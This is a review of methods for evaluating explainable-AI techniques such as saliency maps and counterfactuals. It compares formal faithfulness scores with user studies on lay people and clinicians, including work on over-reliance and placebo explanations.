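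In a test of 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations of an image classifier, the ranking of methods by deletion changed greatly from one baseline to another. The ranking by insertion was much steadier, but for a bad reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so the score mostly reflected how quickly a method turned a meaningless image into one the model could recognise.

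Among the baselines used to replace deleted parts of an image, those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Filling the gap with realistic scenery doesn't solve this. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and a program that fills the deleted background with plausible content puts the snow back. They propose computing a baseline for each model, an image that the model treats as empty, and report a better compromise between removing information and keeping images realistic, though not a complete solution.

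Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, hoping the difference will be more reliable than either score alone. Picard and colleagues found that the resulting ranking also depended on the baseline. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces an explanation method that directly optimises the two curves, and uses the same difference to compare it with other methods. A high score for such a method is much weaker evidence, because the method was built to achieve it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this concern about counterfactual methods, many of which are designed to do well on the measures researchers later use to judge them.

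### Randomised models and known answers

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two checks in 2018 that change the model but not the input. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time from the output backwards, and measures how similar the new saliency map is to the old one. In the second, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network on them. This network can only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct ones. Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the later layers.

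These checks are good at exposing methods that ignore the model, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct. A method that computed the correct attribution and then swapped its two largest values would give (1, 3, 0) in the example above. It would still pass, because its output would change with the model's weights.

Researchers can run a stricter test when they know the right answer in advance. Dembinsky and colleagues found 50 publications that use synthetic data to do this. Some use drawings of flowers in which only certain parts differ between classes, and others use photographs with an inserted patch that determines the label. The model may still have learned something other than the intended rule, especially if two features carry the same information. Researchers can remove that doubt by setting the model's weights by hand, as in *f* = 3*a* + *b*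 + 0*c*, but such models are much simpler than the ones hospitals use. Planting a fault in a realistic model is a related technique. Without a known answer, scores usually give only a rough indication of how methods compare, according to *XAI-Units* (2025).

Comparing explanations with known correct answers has also exposed weaknesses in other formal tests. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti on simple models that imitate a complex model to explain it. Researchers usually judge the simple model by how often its predictions agree with those of the complex one. Guidotti found that high agreement could be misleading, because rule-based methods missed some of the features in the true rules as the number of features grew.

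### Stability and size

An explanation that changes completely when one pixel changes slightly is hard to trust. A common measure of stability takes inputs *x*′ close to *x* and finds the largest value of

‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

which is the change in the attributions divided by the change in the input. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. Size is simpler to measure. The researcher counts the features with an attribution above some threshold, or the number of rules in a rule list. Some have even used the size of the explanation as a compressed computer file.

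Stability and small size are worth little in an explanation that isn't faithful to the model. A heatmap that always marked only the top left pixel would be perfectly stable and as small as possible. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because it has to change when the basis for the model's prediction changes abruptly between two similar images.

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of purely formal testing in medicine. It compares LIME, SHAP and three other methods on four public sets of patient data, and states that no clinicians validated the results. SHAP's explanations reproduced the model's output exactly. LIME's were simpler, but they varied more and reproduced the output less accurately.

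SHAP's perfect result follows from its design, because its attributions for this type of model always add up to the difference between the output and a reference value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such methods pass this kind of test trivially. The wrong attribution (1, 3, 0) also passes, since 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, the model's output. LIME's advantage in simplicity is also uncertain. A shorter list of features is probably easier to read, but depending on the task, it may leave out something a nurse needs to know.

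### Regions marked by experts

When researchers compare a heatmap with an expert's outline of a lesion, the expert draws the outline beforehand and never sees the explanation. A common score is intersection over union, the area inside both the heatmap and the outline divided by the area inside at least one of them. The cruder "pointing game" checks only whether the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the outline. Dembinsky and colleagues found 69 publications that compare explanations with human annotations. They treat these comparisons as tests of plausibility.

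In the example with the scanner tag, a radiologist would outline the fluid. The faithful attribution (3, 1, 0) puts a quarter of its total inside the outline and the unfaithful one (1, 3, 0) puts three-quarters there, so the unfaithful one scores higher. The COVID-19 heatmaps that DeGrave and colleagues examined would likewise have scored lower for correctly highlighting the letters on the film. Methods can also score well by luck, since a map that always marks the middle of a photograph will often overlap with the object in it.

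*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) is the best-known medical study of this kind. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and the researchers compared the outlines with maps from seven saliency methods. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how much agreement one could reasonably expect. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

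The cause of the poor overlap in these cases is unclear. The map may have misrepresented the model, the model may have used something outside the lesion, or the map may have been too coarse to trace a small shape. Poor overlap matters most to a hospital that wants doctors to locate lesions with heatmaps, because the heatmaps fail at that task whatever the cause. Good overlap would be less useful to a doctor deciding whether to believe the flag. Chapagai and colleagues later found that heatmaps can stay on the chest even when the flag is a false alarm.

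### When the tests disagree

Infidelity, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the drop in output that an attribution predicts and the actual drop. Unlike correlation, it depends on the scale of the attributions. The attribution (30, 10, 0) has the right proportions but is ten times too large, so it has perfect correlation but very high infidelity. The table scores all three attributions on the model *f* = 3*a* + *b* + 0*c*, with a zero baseline unless otherwise noted. The correlation and infidelity rows come from deleting one feature at a time.

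| Test | Better score | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (30, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Lower | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Insertion | Higher | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation, average baseline | Higher | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 2.7 | 270 |
| Gap between the sum of the attributions and the output | Lower | 0 | 0 | 36 |
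| Size (features with a non-zero attribution) | Lower | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share inside the radiologist's outline | Higher | 25% | 75% | 25% |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, three established measures of faithfulness, can each contradict the other two about which of two explanations is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to explanations that select a set of features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when it is given only the selected features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model is given everything except those features, so higher is better.

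Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations. A hypothetical model gives a chest film 60 points for fluid in either lung, with nothing extra for fluid in both, and 40 points for an enlarged heart. A film that shows all three signs scores 100. One explanation selects only the fluid in the left lung, and another selects only the heart. The fluid is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it scores 60 on its own and the heart scores 40. Removing the fluid in the left lung doesn't change the film's score, since the right lung also has fluid, but removing the heart lowers it by 40, so the heart is better by comprehensiveness.

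Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is the true one, because an explanation that "accurately reflects the model" could show either that certain features were enough for the result or that the result would have been different without them. They think the choice of measure should depend on the setting, and they work through the case of American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If they are right, someone has to decide what the people receiving the explanation need to know, even when the test itself involves no people.

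Such conflicts are common. LATEC, a 2024 benchmark, covered 17 explanation methods and 20 measures in 7,560 combinations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites it as evidence that conflicting measures make rankings unreliable. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to score broader maps higher, and it advises against ranking methods by insertion alone. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), researchers also choose baselines and thresholds so inconsistently that nobody can reliably compare methods tested in different papers.

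*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results from applying 13 explanation methods and 17 measures to models that read documents such as scanned forms. Several measures of faithfulness agreed with each other moderately or strongly, though the study identified two, infidelity and monotonicity, as unreliable. The best method overall was occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. Many faithfulness tests do nearly the same thing, so occlusion may score well partly because it resembles them. On the model *f* = 3*a* + *b* + 0*c* with a zero baseline, occlusion returns exactly (3, 1, 0).

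### The case for leaving people out

User studies would not have avoided the most serious mistake in these examples. If radiologists had to choose between (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) as explanations of the flag, most would probably choose the second because it emphasises the fluid, and so reject the one that reveals the scanner tag. Nauta and colleagues report this bias towards expected explanations as an argument against user studies. Deletion with a zero baseline gives the right answer here because it does not depend on what radiologists expect.

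In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people, mostly students and research staff, picked the best explanations of how a network recognised animals and said which parts of each animal they considered important. For some animals, the two answers were strongly correlated. For example, people who expected an elephant's trunk to matter tended to prefer one particular method's explanations. Their choices may reflect their own ideas about elephants more than how the network recognised them.

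People in user studies can also mistake a bad model for a bad explanation, as they might have done with the COVID-19 heatmaps. A formal test can show which is at fault, because the researcher can change only the explanation while keeping the model fixed, or randomise the model while keeping the explanation method.

Formal tests are also easier to repeat. Nauta and colleagues quote a complaint that results from user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable", and Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the participants' cultural background. By contrast, Qureshi and colleagues have published their code, as have Saifullah and colleagues, so anyone who doubts their choice of baseline or threshold can change it and rerun the test. Many user studies also rely on online workers, who critics say are often badly paid.

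The strongest practical argument for testing without people is scale. Testing each of LATEC's 7,560 combinations with thirty radiologists for an hour each would take 226,800 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. A hospital also has to test the explanations again whenever it updates its model.

There are strong reasons to run formal tests before studies with people, especially tests with a clear standard for failure. If a heatmap stays the same after a researcher randomises the model's weights, radiologists don't need to evaluate it. High scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the baseline and the measure. Only empirical studies can show whether high scores go with better decisions by doctors.

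## Do formal scores predict what people can do?

A very unfaithful explanation makes a model harder to understand, but the formal scores of existing explanation methods have so far been poor predictors of how well people perform with them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a tightly controlled test of this. They created explanations with a known amount of error, rather than estimating the faithfulness of existing methods, and gave them to 200 online participants.

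Each participant saw a series of curves and predicted whether an imaginary AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers made every curve by adding a feature 30 time points long, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, to a random line of 200 time points that already had peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap marked where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve under the colour and learn the rule. The curves did not represent anything familiar, so participants could not use common sense, as people can with a photograph of a dog.

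One group saw the heatmap centred on the feature. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways by roughly 5, 9 or 14 time points, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. To test forward simulation, participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

Average accuracy in the test was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was statistically significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of ten percentage points. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so it doesn't show that 85% is good enough. Baer and colleagues think real methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about this much,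 so this comparison may be the one that matters most to developers.

The averages combine very different individual scores. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted the AI correctly at least 80% of the time, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 75% right. Lower correctness therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 successful participants described it correctly. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether an incorrect one is worse than none.

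Many participants also overestimated their understanding. In the group whose heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. Ratings of understanding correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, where the correlations were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

Ratings, forward simulation and performance on a person's own task are different results from human studies, so a formal score could predict one without predicting the others.

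### Ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 online participants to rate counterfactual explanations of model predictions. The models predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each explanation was a table with the original case next to the altered one. Participants judged whether it was understandable, plausible, satisfying and detailed enough, and whether the prediction seemed accurate. About 24 people rated each of the 85 explanations.

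The researchers compared these ratings with seven formal scores, such as the number of changed features and the distance between the two cases. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1.

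The correlations within single data sets were stronger but inconsistent. For mushrooms, several scores had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, a partly different set of scores had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another, correlated with ratings in both data sets, but with opposite signs. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. That conclusion may be backwards, because their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. The sizes of the correlations would be the same either way.

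Each data set had only 25 or 30 explanations, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably but not a smaller one. The researchers calculated 126 correlations within the data sets, so about six would probably look significant even if none of the scores was related to the ratings.

Combining the scores helped little. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model and tested the predictions on explanations that had not been used to fit the model. Even the best kind did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time. In one of the more favourable cases, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and explained 33% of the variation, and adding more scores made the predictions worse. The models were fitted to so few explanations that they could easily have missed a real pattern, so a useful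 combination may still exist.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduces PASTA, a much larger benchmark, so a small sample can't explain its results. The researchers trained 24 annotators and collected 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods. The explanations were for classifiers of ordinary pictures, such as animals, rooms and monuments. Five annotators rated each explanation on six questions, including whether it matched how they would explain the label and whether it was easy to understand.

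For the heatmaps, the researchers compared the ratings with a faithfulness score that used ROAD to fill in the deleted pixels. The correlations for the six questions lay between −0.06 and 0.06, so the score accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in ratings. When the researchers used black patches instead of ROAD, the highest correlation was still only 0.11. Stability was more strongly correlated with the ratings. People tended to give lower ratings to heatmaps that changed more when the researchers added noise to the image, with correlations as strong as −0.33. But this measure also depends on the scale of the attributions, so part of the relationship may come from other differences between methods.

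The near-zero correlation with faithfulness is less surprising given that the annotators judged whether an explanation matched their own, which is a test of plausibility.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a model to predict the annotators' ratings and used it to steer an existing heatmap method. A mild adjustment made the highlighted area a little more precise. When they optimised for predicted ratings alone, the heatmaps began to highlight spurious areas and leave out other areas.

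Trust is also an unreliable sign of faithfulness. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) report an experiment with 327 participants, 286 of whom gave valid data. A classifier labelled tweets as offensive or not, and the explanation highlighted either the four words that most influenced the classifier's decision or four random words. Random highlighting lowered trust in a classifier that was 76% accurate, but faithful highlighting didn't. Both kinds lowered trust when the classifier was 97% accurate.

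### Earlier studies of prediction and task performance

The recent studies follow three from 2021, all of which used images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested forward simulation with 1,150 online workers, of whom about 720 passed the checks for careful answers. Three times, participants studied five images with the model's answer and a heatmap, then predicted its answer for seven new images. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the test because a heatmap can give away the model's answer. Participants therefore had to learn a rule and apply it to new images, which is harder than using a heatmap that is still on the screen. Baer and colleagues nevertheless describe these predictions as made from the explanations alone.

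One model told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each score is a group's accuracy divided by that of a group that trained without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for huskies and wolves, raising average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The best methods for leaves scored 1.13. None of the six methods helped with foxes. A placebo heatmap, which marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model, scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks.

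Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion test. They found a weak and possibly negative relationship, since some methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. They show this in a graph but give no coefficient in the main text. Each task had only six methods, so even a correlation of 0.8 would have just missed statistical significance.

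Usefulness was more closely related to how different the highlighted regions looked between the two classes. The heatmaps highlighted similar-looking parts of both kinds of fox, so participants could see where the evidence was but not what it was. This explanation is sensible, but it is based on three tasks that also differed in many other ways.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 online workers masked faces and asked whether each person was happy or angry. At first the workers saw only the 5% of pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, and this rose in steps to 60%. Of the three methods tested, people did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient, a simpler method. The researchers also ran the model on the same masked faces as a formal test. Its accuracy did not rank the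 methods consistently, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

According to the full title, the two kinds of metric "are not correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano compared rankings and did not report a correlation coefficient. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) has the same conclusion and nearly the same abstract, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

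Guided backpropagation helped people most in this experiment, but it failed the check with randomised weights. It tends to pick out edges, which probably makes a masked face easier to recognise whatever the model has learned. Participants didn't need to understand the model, so their success doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to accept or reject a model's labels for photographs of either everyday things or dog breeds. They scored the heatmaps by how well each matched a box people had drawn around the object. The correlations between three such scores and participants' accuracy were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for a second method on both sets.

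These correlations don't directly concern faithfulness, because overlap with a box measures plausibility. They also come only from photographs the model had labelled correctly. The right answer was always to accept the label, so the correlations can't show whether a better-placed heatmap helps people catch mistakes.

Baer and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kares and colleagues, in which questionnaires, objective tests with people and formal scores gave conflicting results about which of three saliency methods was best.

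| Study | Participants | Human result | Formal score | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | 200 online participants | Forward simulation | Correctness fixed in advance | Accuracy of 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as correctness fell |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 167 online participants | Ratings | Seven scores for counterfactuals | 0.31 for one score, under 0.1 for six; varied by data set |
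| Kazmierczak and colleagues | 24 trained annotators | Ratings | Faithfulness with ROAD | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Colin and colleagues | About 720 online workers after checks | Forward simulation | Deletion | Weak, possibly negative |
| Biessmann and Refiano | 62 online workers | Task: recognise an emotion | Model's accuracy on masked faces | Rankings differed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 320 online participants | Task: accept or reject a label | Overlap with a box around the object | −0.12 to 0.22 |

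### What a weak correlation proves

Some of these correlations may be weak only because the measurements were noisy. In the standard model of measurement error, the correlation a researcher observes is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the human result)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true correlation is 0.6, the score has a reliability of 0.8 and the human result has a reliability of 0.3. The researcher would then observe a correlation of only 0.29. This matters for Nguyen and colleagues, who had only about two answers for each combination of image and explanation, and for Liedeker and colleagues, who report that even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable. It is a poor explanation for PASTA, where the annotators agreed fairly well and the correlations were close to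 zero.

The formal score may also be a poor measure of faithfulness. Deletion scores depend heavily on the baseline, so a weak correlation between these scores and human performance doesn't necessarily mean that faithfulness is unimportant. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the right answer in advance.

Real methods also differ in more than faithfulness. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, a method that produces fine, speckled maps was among the least useful for the husky model, which relied on the background, and among the best for the leaf model, which probably relied on veins and edges. Such differences can easily outweigh a moderate difference in faithfulness. These results are therefore compatible with those of Baer and colleagues, who kept the look of the heatmaps the same and found that a large loss of correctness did harm. But a hospital has to choose between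 real methods, and it could not have used the deletion scores in these experiments to identify the one that helps people most.

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might not correlate with people's ratings, because a faithful heatmap looks sensible only if the model works the way people expect. Faithfulness is therefore still worth measuring when the correlation is weak, but a weak correlation is a reason not to present a faithfulness score as evidence that people will understand or benefit from an explanation.

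Good results with people can't replace a test of faithfulness either. Suppose nearly every film with the scanner tag from the earlier example also shows fluid, and a heatmap marks the fluid although the model relies on the tag. A doctor could predict the model's flags almost perfectly from the fluid and would probably rate the heatmap highly. If the hospital then bought a scanner that prints no tag, the model would start to miss fluid, and the doctor would have had no warning from the heatmaps. Forward simulation would have exposed the problem only if the test had included films with fluid but no tag.

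None of the studies in the table used domain experts to compare formal scores with human results. Liedeker and colleagues showed explanations about heart disease to the general public, and Colin and colleagues chose leaves that would be hard for non-botanists. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 people they call experts, but these were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, and the correlations don't include their results.

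Professional knowledge could change the results in either direction. A cardiologist might reject a counterfactual that a layperson finds plausible, perhaps because it changes one measurement but leaves another at a value that no longer fits. Expertise might also protect people from bad explanations. Baer and colleagues cite a bird identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts. A radiologist who can read the film without help may lose less from a misplaced heatmap than a layperson, and may gain less from a correct one.

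## Experiments with lay participants and simplified tasks

Lay people are much easier to recruit than radiologists, so researchers can run large experiments in which everyone sees the same predictions and only the explanation differs. In these experiments, explanations often raise trust in a model without helping people notice its mistakes. It is less clear whether professionals respond the same way, because few researchers have given the same task to both groups.

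### What large samples make possible

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 online workers for four experiments on the prices of flats in New York. Participants had help from a model that multiplied each feature of a flat, such as its floor area, by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predictions. The researchers also assigned people to groups at random, so any differences between the groups must have come from how the model was presented or from chance.

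The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. Participants in the other four groups guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

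The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A test of forward simulation alone would therefore have favoured showing the weights, even though this made people worse at catching the error.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about the unusual flats, and for them, seeing the weights did almost no harm. The weights had probably distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. It would be hard to find enough radiologists for a series like this,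 in which each experiment tests a possible reason for the previous result.

This control makes the experiments less realistic. Participants had little at stake and no professional knowledge, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and found that most took place online. Many used mock-ups instead of a working AI system, partly so that researchers could control how often the AI was wrong. But invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real model.

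### Accuracy and over-reliance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much better than the participants. In one of those studies, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

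Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

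On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced its answer. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanations didn't contribute to the gain. They also made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

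These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The quality of the explanations was probably not the main problem, because highlights picked by hand by one of the researchers did not significantly improve accuracy either. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

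### Predicting the AI and doing the task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results on a simplified task carry over to a more realistic one. They showed two groups of online workers the same 24 photographs of meals and nearly the same explanations, but asked them different questions. The first group (183 people after exclusions) was told each meal's true fat content and predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, a form of forward simulation. The second group (102 people) judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong about a quarter of the time.

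For half the meals, participants who received explanations saw four other meals that the AI had classed as similar, and for the rest they saw a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant could notice this by comparing the churros with the four similar meals.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the fat content |
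|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which explanation people prefer when they judge the meals themselves, and would have missed that one explanation was much better for catching the AI's mistakes. Ratings from the second task would also have been misleading, because people preferred the list of ingredients but were 15 percentage points less accurate with it when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

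They suspect that mental effort explains the difference. The first group had to study the explanations to predict the AI's decisions, and found the ingredients more mentally demanding than the similar meals. The second group could skip the explanations and accept the recommendations. Another 11 people did the second task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most of the first group had. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely. Thinking aloud is a standard way to test software, so the same distortion could affect small studies with professionals.

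The experiment used one task and two kinds of explanation, so it shows that prediction tasks can mislead, but not that they usually do. It is weaker evidence that explanations help at all. In the second group, accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with an explanation as well. But only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's 24 answers as independent, which would make the gain look more certain than it is. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often those 19 people accepted wrong recommendations, so we can't tell whether either explanation reduced over-reliance.

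### Placebo explanations

People may also trust an AI more simply because it gives an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared "placebic" explanations, which contain no new information, with "actionable" ones, which contain information people can use. Their 189 online participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should claim Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money. Everyone did ten practice problems and saw the best ages after each one. A third also read an actionable explanation of why those ages were best, a third read a placebic explanation, and the rest read no explanation. All participants then did ten new problems without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

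People were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of text. On the new problems, however, people who had read the actionable explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (*p* = 0.0025), while the placebo group did no better than the group without explanations. The abstract states that the actionable group outperformed both other groups. This is true of the bonuses, but the difference in errors between the actionable group and the group without explanations was not significant (*p* = 0.07).

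This experiment was about learning. The explanations described correct answers, so participants never had to decide whether to reject bad advice. The same is broadly true of another study with a positive result, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), in which an AI recommended exercises and explained how its choice differed from the one it expected the participant to make. These explanations improved people's own skill more than ordinary ones did, and decisions were about as accurate with either kind.

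Several earlier placebo studies, summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, examine trust in an AI's advice more directly. Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations raised trust in a system for healthy choices as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave a placebo explanation than when it gave none. But people do not always ignore an explanation's content. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps led to different levels of confidence.

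### The pooled results

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without the maps. Of these 47 studies, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. They are a rough guide, because they don't reflect effect sizes and only 53% of all the studies reported a statistical analysis.

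The results depended heavily on the task. Saliency maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a fault in the model, such as reliance on a scanner tag. They rarely helped people who had to classify the images themselves, although people who used the maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test.

When people were judging the model, the maps usually helped more if it was wrong, because they could reveal that it relied on the wrong part of the image. But the maps helped people classify images only if the model was right. This is discouraging for a doctor reading X-rays, who most needs help when the model's flag is wrong.

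Meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many experiments, reach similar conclusions about explanations in general. Müller, Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that people did better with an AI that explained its answers than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave no explanations. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also found that AI support with explanations improved performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

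Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared decisions made with explained AI support to unaided ones. The analysis is large, with 4,589 participants, but a comparison with unaided people can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI support itself.

Explanations may still help in some cases when their average effect is near zero. One possible reason for such an average is that participants already know most of what the explanations could tell them. Guo and colleagues came to this conclusion when they reanalysed an experiment on judging whether texts were positive or negative. They suggest first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it. For a medical tool, the people tested would have to be doctors.

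### Do professionals respond in the same way?

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, at least 62% used lay people, and another 16% probably did but did not describe their participants. Only six used domain experts. Just one study examined whether the level of domain expertise changed the effect of the maps. In that study, by Famiglini and colleagues, radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more expert radiologists benefited more from finely detailed maps than from coarse ones. For the less expert, the colours mattered more, and ordinary heatmaps worked better than maps that used red or blue to show whether a fracture was present.

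*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies and groups users by their experience with machine learning rather than their knowledge of the task. Experience with machine learning may not help much with the task itself. Müller notes that the machine-learning researchers in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gained no more from heatmaps than lay people did.

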